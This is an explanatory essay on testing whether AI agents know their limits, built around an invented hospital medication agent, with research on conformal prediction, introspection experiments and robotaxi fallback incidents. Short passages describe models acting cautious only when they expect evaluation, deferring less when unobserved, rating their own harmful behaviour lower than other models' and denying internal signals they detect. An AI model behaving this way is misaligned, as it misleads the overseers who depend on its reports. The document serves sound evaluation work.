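Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Their proof uses a demanding standard. The detector trains only on familiar examples, then meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions, and the unfamiliar inputs can be anything. Detection counts as learnable only if, given enough training examples, the detector's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate for every such mixture.

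Learning is impossible under these conditions if the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. A weight of 99 could belong to a heavy patient on a ward that uses kilograms or a light one on a ward that uses pounds. The best guess is kilograms if one ward in a hundred has switched to pounds, and pounds if nearly all have. Orders from before the change don't show how many wards have switched, so more of them would not help.

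Fang and colleagues show that even without such overlaps, detection with ordinary neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar results for detectors scored by AUROC.

Detection becomes possible if the unfamiliar inputs are restricted. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of an example it has seen, and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. However, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless the spread of familiar inputs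 is also limited.

These theorems therefore don't rule out useful detectors, and Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in subject and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors. At the hospital, a drug name that isn't in the database is easy to recognise, but an order from the ward that uses pounds may match an earlier order in every field. Its distance from familiar orders would then be zero, so the hospital needs a separate check for the change of units.

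### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method of turning a model's confidence into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose the hospital wants the right decision to be in the set at least 80% of the time, and has nine orders that pharmacists have already marked:

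1. For each order, the agent gives one probability to approving and another to rejecting.
2. The tester calculates a score for each order, equal to 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right decision. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. The tester multiplies the number of orders plus one by 80%, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score, 0.60, becomes the threshold.
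4. For a new order, the set includes each decision whose score would be no higher than 0.60. This means any decision to which the agent gives at least 40%.
5. If the set contains one decision, the agent acts on it. If it contains both, the agent defers.

If the agent assigns 90% probability to approving a new order and 10% to rejecting it, the set contains only "approve", and the agent approves the order. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the set contains both decisions, and a pharmacist checks the order.

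The guarantee comes from ranking the new order's score among those of the nine marked orders. If the ten orders are exchangeable, meaning that every possible sequence of them is equally likely, the new order's score is equally likely to have any rank. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and in each of those cases the set contains the right decision. By the same calculation, a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 marked orders.

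The 80% applies to all orders together, including those whose set contains both decisions and so can't be wrong. If half of the sets contain both, the guarantee still allows errors on 20% of all orders, and these could all fall in the other half. The agent would then be wrong on 40% of the orders it decides itself, so the hospital still has to measure selective risk. Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" to mean the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that a system takes on.

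### When new cases are not like the marked ones

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that the sets can mislead when new cases come from a different distribution. On the ward that uses pounds, the agent might give 95% to approving an overdose. The right decision, to reject it, then has a score of 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the set contains only "approve" and the agent approves the overdose. The threshold was calculated on the assumption that such orders would be as rare as they were among the nine marked ones.

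The guarantee can also fail when the mix of orders changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that when harder cases become more common, sets miss the right answer more often than the guarantee allows. Suppose the hospital's sets contain the right decision for 90% of routine orders and 50% of complex ones. If three-quarters of orders are routine, the sets contain the right decision for 80% of all orders, which meets the guarantee. If only half are routine, that falls to 70%.

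Researchers have extended the method to several kinds of change, which *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reviews. Each extension has its own conditions:

| What changes | How the method responds | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of orders | Gives more weight to marked orders of the kinds that have become more common | The hospital can estimate the new mix, has marked orders of every kind, and the right decision for a given order has not changed |
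| How often each decision is right | Reweights the marked orders by their right decision | Orders that deserve rejection look the same as before, and so do those that deserve approval |
| Anything, within a limit | Accepts a weaker guarantee or produces larger sets | The hospital knows the most that conditions could have changed |
| Conditions over time | Updates the threshold as results arrive | The hospital soon learns which decisions were right |

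The weights are usually estimates, and Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for errors in them. In their experiments, the range of predictions widened as the change grew and narrowed as they collected more data. For the hospital, wider predictions would mean more deferrals, a sensible response to a larger change.

Reweighting can't help with a new drug if there are no marked orders for it. It also fails on the ward that uses pounds, because the right decision for an order that looks the same has changed.

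The cost of a limited change is easy to calculate. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the rule for software that decides when to stop searching for a better solution. If the original guarantee is 1 − α, the new one is:

1 − α − ρ

Here ρ is the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If a ward that supplies 5% of the hospital's orders switches to pounds, ρ is at most 5%, so a 99.9% guarantee for the whole hospital falls to 94.9%. For the ward alone, ρ could be close to 100%, which would leave no guarantee.

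### Testing self-assessment one class at a time

The hospital can't infer how well the agent assesses itself on unfamiliar orders from its results on familiar ones, so it has to test the agent on novelty classes hidden from the supplier. Testers first use ordinary orders and other novelty classes to set the confidence below which the agent defers. They then collect the agent's confidence and forced decisions for each hidden class, as in an ordinary test of self-assessment. Unlike in an ordinary test, they calculate every measure separately for each class and report the worst classes as well as the average.

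Here are invented results for five hidden classes of 200 orders each:

| Hidden class | Wrong when forced to decide | Wrong orders it would defer | Right orders it would defer | AUROC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 60 | 57 | 7 | 0.95 | 2.2% |
| Altered dosing rules | 50 | 46 | 12 | 0.92 | 2.8% |
| New goals | 40 | 36 | 16 | 0.90 | 2.7% |
| Doses split across two orders | 50 | 44 | 18 | 0.88 | 4.3% |
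| Changed units | 20 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 10.0% |
| All 1,000 orders together | 220 | 184 | 62 | 0.88 | 4.8% |

For simplicity, the agent's confidence has two levels, high enough to act or low enough to defer. AUROC is then the average of the share of right decisions on which the agent would act and the share of wrong decisions it would defer. For changed units, these shares are 171 out of 180 and 1 out of 20, so the AUROC is (95% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 0.50.

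On orders with changed units, the agent's confidence predicts its errors no better than chance, although its AUROC is 0.88 overall and averages 0.83 across the five classes. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss this, because the agent gets the fewest orders wrong in this class. It converts weights that would be absurd in kilograms but confidently misreads those that are plausible in either unit. This class accounts for 19 of the 36 wrong decisions on which the agent would act.

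Twenty errors are enough to show a failure this large. If the agent catches only 1 of 20, its true catch rate is very probably below 25%, as long as the cases are reasonably independent. Two or three errors in a class are too few for a useful estimate, so testers should add harder cases until the agent has made more mistakes.

Combining classes can also make self-assessment look better than it is within any of them. Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 orders right in an easy class and 20 of 100 in a hard one, and gives every easy order the same high confidence and every hard order the same low confidence. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each class but 0.88 for the two together. The agent has recognised which class is hard, which helps in deciding whether to defer that whole class, but it can't pick out individual mistakes within either class.

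Campos and colleagues found this effect when they predicted whether programs written in an unfamiliar programming language were correct. Their methods had average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across all the programs. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, the range fell to 0.58 to 0.64, because the methods were mostly identifying difficult problems rather than faulty programs.

The worst of many classes will also look bad partly by chance. Suppose an agent catches 90% of its errors in every class, and the hospital tests 20 classes with 20 errors in each. There is a 59% chance that the agent will catch 15 or fewer in at least one class. The hospital should test the worst classes again with new cases before concluding that they are weak points. The agent's result on changed units is far too poor for chance to explain.

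The hospital should set a minimum for every class in advance, for example that the agent must defer at least 80% of the cases it would otherwise get wrong. If the agent fails on changed units, the hospital can add a conventional program without waiting for the supplier to improve the agent's confidence estimates. The program would compare each new weight with the patient's previous one and hold the order if the new figure is about 2.2 times as large. A pharmacist would still need to confirm the unit for patients with no earlier weight on record.

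## Ruling out other explanations for good self-assessment

Suppose the hypothetical hospital agent defers most of the orders it would get wrong, in every class the hospital tests. It may have some information about its own abilities, but simpler habits could produce the same scores. It may defer orders that would look hard to anyone, rely on common beliefs about what AI can't do, or act cautiously when it expects evaluators to like caution. Each habit would fail on different orders, so the hospital should test for each one.

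### Orders that look hard to anyone

The hospital can train an outside predictor, a program that estimates from each order whether the agent got it wrong, with no access to the agent itself. The hospital trains the predictor on half of the orders that pharmacists have marked and tests it on the other half. If the predictor's AUROC matches that of the agent's own confidence, the comparison gives no evidence that the agent has self-knowledge beyond what can be learned from the marked orders.

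When the agent gives its estimate after checking an order, the predictor should also see what the agent wrote. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their wording is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well.

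Comparing a model with an outsider can also hide the model's self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's internal activity, and others read a different model's activity on the same question. Across whole sets of questions, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

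Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now gave better predictions in every comparison, by about 5%. In mathematics it still gave no advantage. The models were small, but a larger one showed the same pattern.

The hospital can use a second model in a similar way to match orders for apparent difficulty. It selects the orders that only one of the two models gets right, and compares both models' average confidence. These results are invented:

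| | Orders only the agent gets right | Orders only the other model gets right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence | 91% | 79% | −12 points |
| Other model's confidence | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

The agent is less confident on the orders it gets wrong, but most of that drop probably reflects how the orders look rather than self-knowledge. The agent's confidence drops by 12 points on these orders, and the other model's drops by 10 points even though it gets them right.

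Another test uses orders that are harder for people than for the agent, or the reverse. Checking a new drug against the 40 that a patient already takes is tedious for a pharmacist but may be easy for the agent. A note that reads "same dose as yesterday" is easy for a pharmacist who was there yesterday, but hard for an agent that starts a new conversation for every order. If the agent doubts itself on the first order and not on the second, it is estimating how hard the orders are for people.

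*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) measured how hard questions were for the model itself. Fifteen models sorted groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest, then answered each question separately. Questions a model got wrong counted as harder than those it got right, and questions it answered at length counted as harder than those it answered briefly. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than comparable models that don't. The study did not compare the models with an outside predictor, so even the 70% could come from judging how hard the questions look.

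The models were also poor at predicting other aspects of their behaviour. When they predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word, the best model was right 63% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted whether it would answer various requests, some of them dangerous, it was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models' errors on this test were mostly cases where they predicted a refusal and then answered. Ezra and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to predict its output because it cannot run itself to see what it would do. The models they tested are now old, and they counted badly formatted replies as wrong, which lowered some scores.

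### Common beliefs about AI

An agent that has read that language models are bad at arithmetic might defer every order with a long calculation, whether or not it could do the calculation. To detect this, the hospital can show the agent an order and ask it, in separate conversations, to estimate its own chance of success and that of a capable AI agent. If both estimates predict the agent's own results equally well, the first contains nothing specific to this agent.

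Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison with 12 versions of language models on nine tests of behaviour, including how often they succeed, lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations. The researchers then measured the correlation between the predictions and the model's actual behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

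| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves therefore seem to have reflected general expectations of how AI behaves, with little information about how each model differed. Stronger models had somewhat more accurate general expectations but no clear advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Asking a model about itself also biased its answers in its own favour, with estimates of its own harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than its estimates for AI agents in general.

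There was little self-knowledge to find on the test of capability, because the models did badly on mostly the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the predictable variation was specific to a single model. A model's success rates had a correlation of 0.83 with other models' success rates, but only 0.43 with its own predictions. The hospital might therefore learn more about where its agent will fail by trying a few other models on the same orders than by asking the agent. But these predictions were about success rates for whole subjects, so an agent's doubts about a particular order could still be useful.

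Common beliefs about AI may also be out of date. Variengien found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models can identify their model family but not their version, unless their instructions state it. The hospital can test how much its agent relies on such beliefs by telling it in separate runs that it is an old model or a new one. The agent's ability to check orders should stay about the same, so a large change in its confidence would show that it is relying on the label.

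Training a model on records of its own behaviour does not necessarily give it special knowledge of itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained on its own behaviour did predict it better than another model could, and calls the overall evidence mixed.

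### Caution for the benefit of evaluators

An agent's training may have rewarded caution in situations that looked like safety tests. The hospital can check for this by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions that has no bearing on whether an order is correct. Suppose the agent gets 60 of 300 hard orders wrong when forced to decide. With neutral instructions, it defers 50 orders, including 40 of those 60. The hospital then adds that an inspector is reviewing the agent for patient safety. The agent now defers the same 50 orders and 60 more, but the extra deferrals catch only five more errors. Deferring 60 of the remaining 250 orders at random would have caught about as many, so the agent has become more cautious without getting better at picking out the orders it would get wrong.

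The hospital should also test the agent with a sentence that discourages caution, such as a complaint from pharmacists about needless deferrals. If the agent then wrongly approves orders it would otherwise have deferred, an impatient doctor's note could have the same effect.

Changing the stakes requires more care, because an agent should defer more readily when a mistake would be worse, but its estimate of its chance of success should stay the same. The hospital can write pairs of orders that need the same calculation, one for a vitamin and one for a dangerous drug. If the agent is equally accurate on both but gives 98% for the vitamin and 80% for the dangerous drug, its estimate partly measures danger. If the hospital also set a stricter threshold for that drug, it would count the danger twice.

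### Whether models can observe their own processing

If the agent passes these tests, it may have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing about itself that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your behaviour, while other people infer it from what you say and do.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for showing that a model introspects. First, the model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second, the model must produce the report from a representation of its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity passed some threshold could meet only the first condition.

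They then re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first kind, researchers sort sentences into groups by the internal activity each one produces in a model. They show the model some sentences with their labels and ask it to predict the labels of others. In one version, the sentences described acts such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. Models predicted the labels well, but the labels largely matched whether the act was wrong, which a model can work out by reading the sentence.

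When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel broke this link by shuffling the data used to define the groups, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the larger group. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well as the models. These experiments therefore did not meet the first condition.

The second kind of experiment comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to answer a question about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials.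 In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

These results meet the first condition, because the text was the same whether or not Lindsey injected anything. An answer also counted as a success only if it came before the model had written anything that could give the concept away. Injecting the same patterns did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions. In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests the model used some record of its earlier state to judge whether the word was its own.

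Lindsey nevertheless calls the ability "highly unreliable" and says he did not directly demonstrate a representation of the model's own state. The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. A hospital agent would likewise get no warning that its next decision might be affected in this way.

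Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models were detecting the injection or just noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which the instructions told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any injection. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but often reported an injection in the new trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are unable to introspect.

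Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found that models often detect something odd without being able to identify it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. One of them, a Qwen model, reported 54% of the injections at the most favourable depth in the network, but it named no more than 14% of the concepts correctly at any depth. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Injections also made it more likely to answer yes to absurd questions. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

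Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found clear signs of an injection in a Qwen model's internal activity, even though the model denied it in its answers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. A system could likewise know its limits but misreport them, so testers have to check its reports against its behaviour.

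Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, have also found evidence of a more limited signal that is closer to what the hospital needs. They identified circuits that help models distinguish names they know from names they don't. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions fits this evidence, because it grew in the deeper layers of the network, as it would if the model were retrieving its own memories. A developer could strengthen or weaken such a signal and watch the hospital agent's behavior to test whether the signal causes it to defer.

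But like any measure of familiarity, such a signal would not show whether the agent can check the order correctly. Ashuach and colleagues also cite an analysis in which a model's internal activity looked the same whether it recalled a correct fact or a false one it had learned.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Much of the apparent introspection has other explanations, which Shiller says generally weaken the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are commercial models that only their developers can test this way, so Shiller puts the burden on those developers to show that their models are different.

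### How much the mechanism matters

For orders like those the hospital has tested, accurate deferral is enough, whatever produces it. The 3/n rule does not depend on why the agent was correct, and an agent that only recognises hard-looking orders is still useful if those are the orders it gets wrong.

The opposing view is that the mechanism determines whether the accuracy will carry over to untested cases. Yax and colleagues' experiment supports this: their models' trained confidence followed accuracy on familiar topics but consistency on unfamiliar ones. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy. This did little to help it name the concepts, and even a model trained to name them gained little ability to control them. A perfect score on one test of self-knowledge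 may therefore reflect a skill that is useful only on that test.

Knowing the mechanism behind the agent's self-assessment also helps the hospital predict where the agent will fail. If the agent's confidence depends on how hard an order looks, it will approve overdoses on the ward that records weights in pounds, because the orders there look routine. If it relies on common beliefs about AI, it may keep deferring long calculations after an upgrade has made it good at them. If it is cautious to please evaluators, it will defer less once it no longer expects anyone to check. The hospital can test these predictions before it extends the agent's work to a new kind of order.

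Even an agent that can introspect may not defer when it should. If it consistently misreads pounds as kilograms, for example, it may have no internal sign of the mistake to report.

The first of the two conditions for introspection matters more to the hospital than the second. If the agent's confidence contains no information beyond what the order reveals, the hospital can replace it with an outside predictor that staff can inspect and correct. If the confidence contains more information, the hospital can use it to catch mistakes the predictor would miss, even if it comes from a crude threshold on internal activity rather than a representation of the agent's own processing.

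## Testing what happens when the system says it has reached its limit

When an agent correctly defers an order, the patient is protected only if the steps that follow also work. Suppose the invented hospital agent would get 100 orders wrong if it handled them alone. It defers 90 of them to pharmacists, who open 95% of those before the dose is due and make the right decision on 90% of the orders they open. Only about 77 of the 100 orders then get the right decision in time. A test of the agent alone would show only that it catches 90%, so the hospital has to test the agent and its pharmacists together.

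### What the system can do instead of deciding

The agent has four options for an order it can't handle, and each is safe only under certain conditions:

| Option | At the hospital | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hold the order | Waiting does little harm, as with a vitamin but not with an urgent antibiotic |
| Ask | Ask the ward whether a weight is in pounds | Someone who knows the answer is available |
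| Hand over | Pass the whole order to a pharmacist | The pharmacist has the time, information and skill to decide |
| Continue in a reduced mode | Decide only orders whose dose doesn't depend on weight | The agent can tell which orders the problem affects |

A system that stops when it reaches its limit can still cause harm. Engineers of automated vehicles call their usual fallback a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky thing the car could do. A car that stops at a junction may block an ambulance, and a system that holds a medical order may leave a patient without treatment.

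Systems that can only recommend or stay silent tend to recommend too early. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that in 42 patients, a language-model system acted without gathering information it needed. One patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The system spotted the danger and recommended withholding the methotrexate, but a specialist should have advised first because withholding it could have brought back a serious illness. The evaluation suggests giving such systems a way to request more information.

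*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, a person tells a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but there is more than one bowl, and microwaving the wrong one could start a fire. A language model proposes possible actions, and conformal prediction narrows them to a set that should contain the right one. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks which bowl the person means. KnowNo is designed to reach a chosen success rate with as few questions as possible.

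The person's answer also has to be right. If a robot requests help on about 40% of its tasks and people answer one request in 20 wrongly, the wrong answers spoil 2% of all tasks. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin had sent a sensible question to a person, who answered it incorrectly.

### A car that moved and cars that waited

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs the next few seconds from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off again and dragged her 20 feet. It might have continued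 for up to 100 feet, but the software halted it after detecting a slipping wheel. The software had still not detected that someone was underneath.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Of the four outcomes, this was overreach, and the fallback itself caused it. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, but it requires the car to know where everyone is, which is hard just after a collision. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff. He also suggests that Cruise may have designed the car this way because it had been heavily criticized when its stranded cars blocked traffic.

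Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when they sent staff requests to confirm that the cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's filing to a California regulator (Waymo, 2026), signals began to fail at noon, but the cars had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. Some cars stood at junctions until someone answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

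Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. In the rest, Waymo employees or others moved the car manually. The total overstates how many stops were caused by dark traffic signals, because it includes stops for congestion and other causes.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the cars still had to get off the road.

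Most of these requests were probably unnecessary, but Waymo cautions that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages.

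A general instruction to be more cautious would have helped the Cruise car but made Waymo's congestion worse. Testers therefore have to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting for each situation that triggers a fallback. After a collision, waiting a few seconds does little harm, while moving can kill someone. At a dark signal, one car can wait safely for a minute, but hundreds of waiting cars can block traffic across a city.

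### When one surprise affects every order

The invented hospital could be overwhelmed in the same way. On a normal day, its agent defers 15% of 2,000 orders, so pharmacists receive 300. They can handle 400, which takes 20 hours of work. Then an update to the record system changes the unit of weight across most of the hospital. The agent detects that many weights look wrong and defers 60% of orders, so pharmacists receive 1,200 and can't handle 800 of them.

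If the hospital fixes the problem overnight, the next day's 300 deferrals leave room for only 100 orders from the backlog. Clearing all 800 would take eight days, and many of those patients need their medicine within hours.

A planner who treats orders as independent would never expect this. If each order has its own 15% chance of deferral, the standard deviation of the daily total is:

√(2,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 16

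If deferrals were independent, more than 400 would occur on about one day in a billion. But if the hospital changes its record system once every five years, and each change confuses the agent, overload occurs on about one day in 1,800, so the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of several hundred thousand. Even a correlation of 0.05 between orders would raise the standard deviation from 16 to about 160, and a day with 400 deferrals would be unremarkable.

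The same surprise can also reduce the number of people available to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo's facilities lost power too. A fault in the hospital's network could likewise block the agent's access to patients' records and slow the pharmacists who take over.

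Unlike KnowNo's rule, some newer deferral methods account for the helper's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with a queue. The penalty for one more deferral is the expert's normal penalty plus the extra delay it causes, and this total never falls as the queue grows. The best policy is to defer a case only while the queue is shorter than a limit that depends on the system's confidence in that case.

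The hospital's agent normally approves an order only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 1,000. If a long queue makes each deferral as burdensome as ten checks, the limit rises to 1 in 100. The higher limit is reasonable if the queue is long because two pharmacists are ill, but dangerous if a change in units caused the queue, because the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are then least reliable. In that case, the hospital should have the agent hold the orders and have pharmacists check the most urgent ones first.

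A better remedy is to treat the surge as one problem, because the 900 extra deferrals have a single cause and one call to the people who run the record system could resolve nearly all of them. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology law, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, a jam that is hard to clear if remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests.

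The hospital can set a similar alarm. If orders arrive evenly, the agent defers about 12 an hour on a normal day and 50 an hour after the change. An alarm set at 25 deferrals in an hour would sound after about 30 minutes, and chance alone would set it off about three times a year. The agent should also record a reason for each deferral, so whoever answers the alarm can see that most of the deferrals concern weight.

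Sending the overflow to a second AI model is less promising. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which passing doubtful cases to another model, based on the first model's confidence, did not reduce the cost of reaching a given accuracy. A second model might also misread the same weights.

Deferral can overload people even without a surge. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes software that classifies images of the digestive tract. Its accuracy on the cases it kept rose from 68.3% to 85.2%, but only when it sent 75% of cases to experts. Even then, it recognised only 61% of the abnormal images it kept. At the hospital, deferring 75% of cases would mean 1,500 deferrals a day.

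### How people read an AI's confidence

A system often gives an answer with some sign of doubt instead of deferring outright, so a person must decide whether to rely on it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's wording but not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

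The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Longer explanations made these readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When the researchers made the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people's confidence changed accordingly. The gap between people and models narrowed when the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's own answers became no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

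The models are old and the participants were not experts, so pharmacists may do better. But a pharmacist could also struggle with the orders the agent finds hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

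Explanations can increase people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. After they also read its explanation, they got 48.8% right but were more confident. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so the participants would probably have done better by always following it.

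A confidence percentage beside each order may have little effect on pharmacists. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict people's decisions to switch. According to the review in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the accuracy people observe influences them more than the confidence an AI states. The hospital could show pharmacists the agent's record on similar orders, such as "wrong on 47 of the last 100", and test whether this works better than a percentage.

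### What professionals do with a deferral

Researchers often estimate the value of deferral by combining decisions that people and an AI made separately. This assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has deferred will decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. They decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment.

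The clinicians handled three written cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each cause. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. The results are for the decisions on which the AI was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect filter:

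| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the predictions they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

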